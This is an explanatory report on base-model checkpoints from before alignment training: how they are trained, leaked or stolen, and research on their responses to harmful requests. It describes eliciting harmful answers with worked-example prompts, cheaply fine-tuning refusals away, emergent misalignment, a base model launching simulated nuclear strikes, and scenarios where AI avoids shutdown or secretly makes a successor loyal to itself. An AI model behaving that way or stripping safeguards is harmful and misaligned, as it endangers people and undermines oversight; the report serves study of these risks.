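# Language model weights from before alignment training: how they are traded, leaked and stolen, and how access to them is governed

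## What a checkpoint from before alignment training is

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Some checkpoints date from before alignment training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

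Early checkpoints become a security question when they leave the developer's machines. They have not been trained to refuse requests, but often they have not learned to help with them either. This weakens the common claim that the lack of refusal training makes them more dangerous than the finished model. How much it weakens the claim depends on what each stage of training does to the weights.

### From text predictor to assistant

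Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other writing. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, defines the loss, the quantity that pretraining tries to make small. For a single text it is

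$$\text{loss} = -\log P_\theta(x_1) \;-\; \log P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \;-\; \dots \;-\; \log P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1 \dots x_{T-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x_1 to x_T for the tokens of the text in order, and each P for the probability the model gave a token, given the tokens before it. Pretraining lowers the average of this loss over all the texts in the training data. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

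The formula does not reward an answer for being useful or safe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

Mid-training follows, using far less data of much higher quality. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training run at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and mid-training used 100 billion, which the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team then trained the model on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents so that it could handle long inputs.

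Towards the end of these stages, developers also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the step each update takes in changing the weights. This is called annealing. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the weights are close to a good solution late in training, so large steps risk jumping past it, while small ones let the model settle and reduce the noise from individual batches of data. The model at the end of these stages is the base model.

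Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. The developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, with special markers separating the user's words from the assistant's. The loss usually excludes the request, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict requests. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. According to Lambert, a well-documented recipe from late 2024 used around a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

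Lambert shows the effect of post-training, which is everything from instruction tuning onwards, by giving two models the same unfinished sentence: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and went on to an executive order, an online gambling deadline and remarks about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute built on the same base, replied that George W. Bush was president, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both sets of weights contained the fact, but only Tülu 3's output was written as an answer to a question.

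Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards answers that people prefer. It needs a way to score answers, so the developer first trains a reward model. In the InstructGPT project about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give the preferred answer y_w of any pair a higher score than the rejected answer y_l, by minimising

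$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ squeezes the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then generates answers of its own, and the optimiser looks for weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

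The first term is the average reward over prompts x from a collection D and answers y that the current model π gives to them. The second term penalises the model for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimiser tends to exploit flaws in the reward model, which only approximates human judgement, and produce answers that score well but read badly. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term that kept rewarding next-token prediction on pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some public tests.

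A developer who trains with a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint has to keep it loaded on the training machines for the whole stage, which complicates the precaution of deleting early weights as soon as they have served their purpose.

RLHF teaches a model whatever the raters reward, which need not include refusal. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first even when a request was potentially harmful, though in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A model can therefore refuse very little after RLHF. Developers have to add safety training deliberately, and that training can now involve more than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI's researchers trained to keep its output within safety limits while still giving what help it could, such as general information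 or a safer alternative. On requests with both innocent and harmful uses, it was safer than a model they had trained to refuse outright, and on plainly malicious requests it was about as safe.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which pursues the same objective as RLHF but trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. People tend to call this RLHF too.

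The newest large stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Instead of a human rater, a program checks the model's work by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. This stage improves skills such as mathematics and coding, and it produces the long written-out reasoning that current models generate before they answer. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 147,000 GPU-hours on this stage for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. The share has risen steeply since. Several developers now also train a set of specialist models, each with valuable weights that users never see, and merge their skills into one release. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4.

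Post-training seems to draw out abilities a base model already has and, when it uses enough compute, to add new ones. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capability in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. If that were right, someone with a stolen base model would need little more than a few thousand good examples to complete it. Lambert accepts part of the hypothesis. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis, from which a team can draw much more speed over a season, and points to a small open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. But he rejects "superficial", because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores well beyond mathematics. He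 thinks the idea that post-training only extracts existing ability fits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used at the frontier. If he is right, a base checkpoint is worth less, relative to the finished model, as developers move more of their computing into the later stages.

### Four models that people confuse

| Model | Who makes it, and from what | Follows instructions | Refuses harmful requests |
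|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer, before post-training | Unreliably; it continues text | No training to do so |
| Helpful-only model | The developer, usually for internal testing | Yes | No training to do so, or the developer has undone it |
| Aligned release | The developer, for users | Yes | Yes |
| Uncensored model | Usually an outsider, from an aligned release or a base model | Yes | Rarely; someone has removed the refusals or tuned the model to answer everything |

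A base model and a helpful-only model would be very different things to steal, although writers often confuse them because neither refuses requests. A helpful-only model has been through instruction tuning and often most of the later training, so it answers questions directly and with whatever skill the developer has trained into it. Developers make such models to learn what a system could do for a malicious user if its safeguards failed. Anthropic, for example, tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 alongside snapshots with full safety training. An intruder who copied a helpful-only model would have a working assistant that doesn't refuse, while one who copied the base model would still have to do the post-training.

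An uncensored model behaves much like a helpful-only one, but outsiders can make it from public weights. This makes it a natural comparison for any claim about leaked base weights. If anyone can remove the refusals from a public model of similar capability, a stolen checkpoint is not valuable because it lacks them.

Most people use "pre-RLHF checkpoint" to mean the base model, but the term can also literally mean a checkpoint that has had instruction tuning and no RLHF. Such a checkpoint already answers questions, and it may already refuse requests if the developer included refusals in the example answers.

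### How "base" became blurred

The word "base" used to mean a model trained only on ordinary text, but it no longer does. An unusually clear example came in January 2026, when the American company Arcee AI announced a 400-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one of the weights) in *Trinity Large*. The company offered three checkpoints from a single training run. Trinity-Large-Base had completed all 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, Trinity-Large-TrueBase was a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens, and Preview had received light post-training and could chat.

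Arcee AI said it published TrueBase because "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, describes a checkpoint taken before the model saw any instruction data and before the learning rate began to fall, and warns that it is "not aligned for safety". Olmo 3 Base is an example of a base release trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included that data, along with worked reasoning, in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training.

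Arcee's own labels are not fully reliable either. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the card for the 17-trillion-token version, gives the amount of instruction data as "None". But the card counts the long-context stage as part of the checkpoint, and Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, list instruction-style data among the material for that stage. It included FLAN, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and they say they added it to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Even TrueBase was not trained purely on text written by people. The full data mix contained more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and for some of it Arcee's data supplier had rewritten web pages as questions and answers.

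OpenAI's davinci-002, an older model, is closer to the original meaning of "base model". *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats it as a relatively "clean" example from before alignment, and notes that outsiders cannot rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on the output of other language models. The label "base" now indicates where the developer stopped training but little about the training data, so experimental results from one base model may not hold for another.

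The Trinity checkpoints also give rough estimates of what each stage of training adds. Between TrueBase and Base, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 48 to 65 percent, while the score on a trivia test rose only from 81 to 83. The seven trillion extra tokens, the richer data and the annealing were all introduced together, so nobody can tell which caused the gains. From Base to Preview, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 44 to 63 percent after what Sirovatka and colleagues call a relatively light post-training phase. Some of that gain may come from differences in prompting between the two tests, but it still strongly suggests that post-training changes more than a model's style.

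### Weights as a file

A model is stored as a folder of large files whose total size is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of the largest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base 1.6 trillion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the base version stores most of them in one byte each, so it takes up about 1.6 terabytes. At two bytes each, a common choice, it would take up 3.2 terabytes. The finished release stores a large part of its parameters in half a byte each, so in this case the base version is the larger file, though either would fit on a consumer hard drive.

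A checkpoint that a developer saves in order to resume training is larger still, because it also holds the state of the optimiser. For AdamW, a common choice, that state includes two running averages for every weight. With it, someone can continue the run from the exact point where it stopped. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes downloading the end-of-pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, with its optimiser state, and running mid-training from there.

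They also saved new checkpoints every 1,000 updates in mid-training and instruction tuning, and every 200 steps in the final reinforcement learning. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses Pythia, a family of small research models whose makers published 154 checkpoints for each size. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the full set takes up 436 gigabytes, or 2.8 gigabytes a copy, which matches the rule of thumb of two bytes per parameter. Both are open research projects, and a company may well keep fewer copies, but the "base model" that a security team has to guard is seldom a single file in one place.

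Once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer cannot take it back, see what the holder does with it, or repair it. The developer can do all three with a model it hosts.

The public folder for DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains the weights, in pieces of 13.9 gigabytes, and short commands that start the model on the user's own server. Requests then stay on the user's own computers. A company that hosts its model can log requests, filter answers, close an abuser's account and replace the weights overnight when someone finds a flaw. Someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account to close, and can keep using the old weights if they choose not to install a corrected version.

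Deleting the original does not help much either, because other people's copies remain. teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Pro GGUF*, a third party's conversion of the same model into a compressed format for local use, would still exist if DeepSeek deleted its own files. A website may agree to take down the copies it hosts, but nobody has a list of the copies on private disks.

Hardware limits who can use the weights, because they have to fit into the memory of specialised chips and most people do not own enough of them. But a model can need less memory than its file size suggests. Sirovatka and colleagues shrank each weight of their 400-billion-parameter model to one byte and ran it on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A company, a university or a criminal group with money can buy or rent such a machine.

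Weights leave a developer's control in four ways. In publication, the developer posts them for anyone to download, as Arcee did with TrueBase and several larger companies have done with their own base models. In a paid transfer, a customer receives a copy under a contract. A leak happens when someone the developer trusted with the weights passes them on. Theft is copying by someone with no right to the weights, whether an intruder who breaks into the network or an employee who exceeds their permissions. Two other practices look similar but do not transfer the weights. With hosted checkpoint access, a customer pays to use or further train a checkpoint that stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can still monitor the customer's use and cut off access. With distillation, someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which can copy much of its ability.

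## Experiments on how base models respond to harmful requests

People who call a base model dangerous may be worried about misuse, because the model could give useful help to someone who wants to write malware or run a fraud. They may instead be worried that the model has harmful tendencies of its own and could produce threats, lies or destructive decisions that nobody asked for. A model can have one problem without the other, since it might answer any criminal's question but otherwise behave well, or produce alarming text but be no use to a criminal.

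Misuse is the bigger worry with stolen or leaked weights, because whoever holds the file decides how to use it. Harmful tendencies matter more to people who build ordinary products on a base model or let one act without supervision. Researchers test for the two problems differently, so a result about one is poor evidence about the other.

### Whether a base model will help someone who means harm

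A base model given only a question may repeat it, invent more questions, or supply some background and drift off topic. By early 2024, many people saw this as a kind of safeguard. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested that belief on five publicly downloadable base models: Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and two Chinese models with 7 billion parameters each, Baichuan2 and InternLM.

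The researchers collected 240 requests, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: relevance (how well the answer obeyed the malicious request), clarity, factual accuracy, depth and technical detail. The risk score was the average of the five.

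In one condition the base model saw the request alone. In another, the team put worked examples in front of the request, which show a text predictor what sort of text it is supposed to continue. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the chat versions of the same models on a small amount of harmful data and gave them the request alone. The average scores were:

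| Model | Base model, request alone | Base model, with worked examples | Chat version fine-tuned for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

When prompted with worked examples, every base model scored higher than the version that the team had deliberately trained to be harmful. The examples required no training or special hardware. Poor instruction-following may still stop someone who gives up after getting a rambling answer, but it is a weak barrier against anyone who knows how text predictors work.

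The table's comparison with fine-tuned models is less even than it looks, because those models never received the worked examples. The experiment shows that a good prompt can bring a base model up to roughly the level of a crudely retrained one, but not that the base model is more dangerous to hold.

The risk score also mixes harmfulness with good writing, so a well-written answer that didn't help a malicious user could count as riskier than a clumsy attempt to comply. Wang and colleagues also tested a fixed prompt that other researchers had designed to make base models behave like aligned assistants. With that prompt, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 for relevance, meaning it hardly ever did what the malicious user wanted, but its clear and accurate answers raised its average to 3.29. When the same model received the request alone, its average was lower, at 3.13, although its relevance was 3.55.

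The main result holds despite this objection, because worked examples raised the separate scores for relevance and technical detail in all five models. The scores for detail rose from between 1.5 and 2.2 to between 2.9 and 3.5, which is still well below the maximum.

Model size made almost no difference to the scores. With worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.30 and the 70-billion-parameter version 4.20, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the risk does not vary much with size. It seems more likely that the scale was too coarse, since a model ten times as large ought to contain a good deal more knowledge. GPT-4, which graded the answers, was probably scoring whether they looked like good answers. People who checked its explanations for the scores approved 87.5% of them, which is some evidence that its grading is consistent with human readers' judgment. Nobody established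 whether the answers would have worked, or whether they contained anything a user couldn't have found with a search engine.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found separate evidence that a base model already holds much of what the finished model knows. They compared where Llama 3.1 8B stores simple facts before and after post-training. They ran each version on a true sentence and a matching false one, such as one that puts Seattle in France. They then copied internal activity from the true run into the false run, one position at a time, and recorded which copies pushed the model's verdict towards "true". The resulting maps for the base model and Meta's finished version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of facts.

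When the researchers inserted the base model's internal activity for a stored fact into the post-trained model, it nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. The experiments used simple facts about cities, number sizes and Spanish vocabulary, so the result doesn't extend to the long chains of technical work that a serious attack would need. Such work depends more on skills that developers now train in the later stages.

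### Why some base models refuse

Base models refuse harmful requests fairly often, so refusal does not come only from safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 harmful instructions on the base and chat versions of three models, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and the first LLaMA with 7 billion. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not refusing at random.

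They proposed that the refusals come from assistant text in the pretraining data. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have been pasting its answers, including refusals, onto the web. A model that learns to predict recent web text therefore learns that a harmful question to an AI assistant is often followed by a refusal.

Refusals in base models may also result from developers' choices about training data. In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan drew attention to how developers prepare modern pretraining data. Qwen2's developers trained it on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data. If the training data contains few examples of people answering a harmful question, the model becomes more likely to continue with a refusal.

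But LLaMA 1 is evidence against the ChatGPT explanation, because its web data all dates from before ChatGPT's release and it still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt, whereas its chat version moralised at length. When the researchers artificially strengthened its tendency to refuse, the model often claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A follow-up in the discussion tested Pythia 12B, whose training data is public and contains no obvious source for such replies. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming it wasn't capable of helping.

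One commenter offered a simpler explanation that fits these results fairly well: assistants in ordinary human writing often decline harmful orders too. A base model predicts what the character in the text would do next, so it would probably predict a less scrupulous reply from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". If that is right, the refusals depend mostly on the scene the prompt sets up and would offer little protection against someone who can write a different one, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found.

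Refusal rates also vary widely. Du and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful prompts from a different collection, and the base model refused 21%. Meta's finished version refused 98%. A version with instruction tuning but no RLHF refused 99%, so a checkpoint that is literally "pre-RLHF" can refuse as often as a finished release. Kissane and colleagues warned against relying on their exact percentages, because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

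Both teams counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" at the start of the answer. This may miss refusals that are worded differently. More importantly, a base model that repeats the question or writes nonsense counts as not refusing, even though it has given no help. The 48% figure therefore does not mean that base models helped with the other 52%.

The two teams appear to disagree about how post-training changes refusal inside the model. Both worked with a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and that researchers can strengthen or suppress. Kissane and colleagues took the pattern from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma and found that it also controlled refusal in the base models. They concluded that post-training had mostly strengthened a mechanism that was already there. Du and colleagues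 tried applying the base models' patterns to the post-trained models, which mostly failed. When they suppressed the base model's pattern in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model still refused 95% of harmful prompts. They reported the same limited transfer for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, two of the models Kissane's team had used.

These findings can both be true. Pretraining seems to leave a rough and unreliable habit of refusal, and post-training turns it into something sturdier that no longer depends on the original pattern. (Outsiders can still remove the sturdier kind if they hold the weights.)

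Finished releases also vary in how often they refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an instruction-following model from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but someone who wants a model that seldom refuses would not necessarily need a base model or a stolen one.

### Whether a base model has harmful tendencies of its own

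*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with simulated wargames. Eight copies of a model played eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The team ran three scenarios ten times for each of five models, including GPT-4 and its base version.

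Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions in all three scenarios. They made up about 0.1 to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5, a chat model, and GPT-4 never launched one. The base model sometimes gave casual reasons for its actions, explaining one attack by remarking that many countries have nuclear weapons and then writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

A model that chose actions carelessly would produce much the same numbers as one with a violent disposition. A player who picked blindly from 27 actions would choose any given one 3.7% of the time, so a 7% rate for nuclear strikes doesn't require a preference for them. Rivera and colleagues expected the base model to give less precise answers, and described it as unpredictable and unlike the models that companies deploy. They also averaged severity scores across all actions, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base in every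 scenario, partly because GPT-3.5 took roughly twice as many actions. The results are a clear reason not to put a base model in charge of something, but it is much less clear that the model had any preferences.

A base model's tendencies must come from its training text, which a more recent experiment changed directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web data. For the second, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, which eliminated about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

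The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. The harmful action always offered some benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The table shows the share of harmful choices. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the main questions. The team held out the other set of questions to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

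| Training text | Main questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues interpret this as a self-fulfilling effect, in which a model trained on text about treacherous AI predicts that an AI assistant will be treacherous and behaves that way itself. The drop from 45% to 9% is strong evidence that training text can change how a model behaves as an assistant. The evidence that text about treacherous AI makes a model more harmful is weaker. Choosing at random between the two options would give a harmful answer half the time, so at 45% and 51% the models seem to have no clear preference for harm. The added stories of bad behaviour also made no difference on the held-back questions.

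Some of the effect lasted after the team gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with added good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one after this training.

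Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base training still produced most of the benefit. A developer who uses this method could therefore have an early checkpoint trained without the examples and a later "base model" trained with them. The two would behave differently even though neither had been through post-training.

These models were small and far less capable than frontier models, and each version came from a single training run. Choosing between two written options is also very different from carrying out a plan. The team acknowledges this limit and says its scores measure propensities rather than execution.

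Helpful-only models provide a different kind of evidence because they can follow instructions properly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. The company made it by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data and then rewarding the model for answering everything. The test used 44 prompts that did not obviously ask for anything harmful, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

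The helpful-only model scored 7%. About half of the answers counted in that score recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model showed no general hostility across the rest of the questions. The OpenAI team thinks the helpful-only training caused these answers, because it rewarded the model for offering cruel insults and self-harm instructions on request. If so, the 7% figure is weak evidence about base models, which have had no such training. The result does show that "the same model without refusals" can be a misleading description of a helpful-only model.

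Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on code with deliberate security holes, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced it with bad advice about health, law and car repair. The helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree when trained on written examples of bad advice. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Safety training seems to give some protection against emergent misalignment, but only under some training methods.

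In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) extended the comparison to base models, including very large ones. They trained two copies of each of 12 open-weight models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, a format that suits base models and assistants equally well. When one sentence began with a betrayal of trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

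Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned, and damage was measured as the gap between the two copies' scores. For the finished DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap was 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in another. For its base version, the gaps were 1.3 and 2.3, and only the larger was statistically significant. The pattern reversed at 30 billion parameters, where the base version of Qwen3 had a significant gap in one of two runs and the instruct version had one in neither. Base models were therefore not consistently easier or harder to corrupt than finished ones.

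The automated grading adds some doubt, because when GPT-4.1-mini scored a sample of 100 completions, its agreement with Claude was 0.63 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect, just under the usual threshold of 0.667. With only two runs per model, modest differences between base and instruct versions could easily be noise. Both versions also had extra training before they were compared, so the gap between them measures how a base model responds to bad training and doesn't show how it behaves without that training.

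There is even less evidence from large models on misuse. Published tests of harmful requests on base models seem to stop at about 70 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has 1.6 trillion. Most of the data comes from Llama 2 models, which date from 2023. There is little direct evidence yet on how a base model of DeepSeek's size, trained on recent data containing many instructions and much assistant text, would respond. It would probably be easier to get a usable answer from than Llama 2 was, but it might also refuse more often when someone simply asks.

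## Experiments on whether safeguards survive once someone has the weights

A finished release refuses most harmful requests and a base model refuses fewer, but this makes the base model more dangerous to lose only as long as the finished release keeps refusing. Anyone who has the finished release's weights can change them. If a few hours of work removes the refusals, the finished release becomes the more dangerous of the two, because it also follows instructions.

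### What a leaked base model adds

How much harm a leak does depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that openly available weights add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that explains facts about a virus may have a marginal risk near zero if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

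To estimate the marginal risk of open weights, an analyst identifies a specific threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open weights increase the risk, assesses how easily the defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

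They also tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tailor open image models to a particular victim and run them on a phone. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and would have to be redone, because models have since become far better at programming.

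The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the weights with, and a leaked base model has at least three sensible comparisons.

Unlike a closed model, a leaked base model is outside any provider's control. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that people have found easy ways around even the filters that companies run on hosted models. The marginal risk could still be large if the leaked model is well ahead of anything the public can download. In that case, the danger comes much more from its abilities and the loss of control over them than from the missing refusal training.

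A leaked base model differs from an open aligned release of the same model only in lacking the post-training. Its marginal risk over that release therefore depends on how much work it takes to remove the release's refusals and how much removing them damages the model.

Refusing less gives a leaked base model no advantage over the uncensored models already online. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A leaked base model adds to the risk only if whoever obtains it can turn it into a more capable model than these.

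### The cost of removing refusals

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. However, a model without refusals is dangerous only if it can provide dangerous information.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined willingness and knowledge in one measure. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. To estimate what a model knew, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. To estimate willingness, they gave each model 283 openly harmful questions about biology, and an automated grader judged whether it had complied. They then multiplied the results:

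$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy on the knowledge test} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

The safety gap is the amount by which this score rises when someone removes the safeguards. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, answered 85% of the knowledge test correctly and complied with 3% of the harmful requests, for a score of 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After the team removed its refusals, it still answered 85% correctly but complied with 80% of the requests. Its score rose to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, a safety gap of 0.65.

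The team did the same for models of five sizes in the Llama 3 family. The last three columns here follow from their figures for accuracy and compliance:

| Model size | Accuracy after removal | Complied before | Complied after | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
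| 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point. Meta's safety training had made the models comply less often without changing what they knew. The removal took only a few dozen examples and a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, even for the largest model. A different technique, which the team could not apply to the 405B model, raised compliance further, to 98% for the 8B model and 99% for the 70B model.

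Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. It does overall, but the 70B model has a smaller gap than the 8B model. It was more dangerous after the removal (0.64 against 0.53), but it had also refused less to begin with. Weaker initial refusal reduced the gap even more in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, complied with 74% of the harmful requests as released, and the attempt to remove its safeguards lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.23. At 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.77.

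A small gap can therefore mean that the safeguards were weak from the start. For assessing the risk from stolen or leaked weights, the score after removal is more useful than the gap, because it estimates what the holder would end up with. That score rose with model size throughout the Llama family. It also rose in the Qwen family, but levelled off at the two largest sizes.

The scores are only rough proxies. The team acknowledges that multiplying the two rates could overstate the danger, because a model that can answer harmless multiple-choice questions may not be able to answer a harmful open-ended one. The knowledge test is also easier than it looks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The 1B model's 57% therefore shows much less knowledge than it seems to, and the real difference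 in knowledge between small and large models is probably wider than the table suggests.

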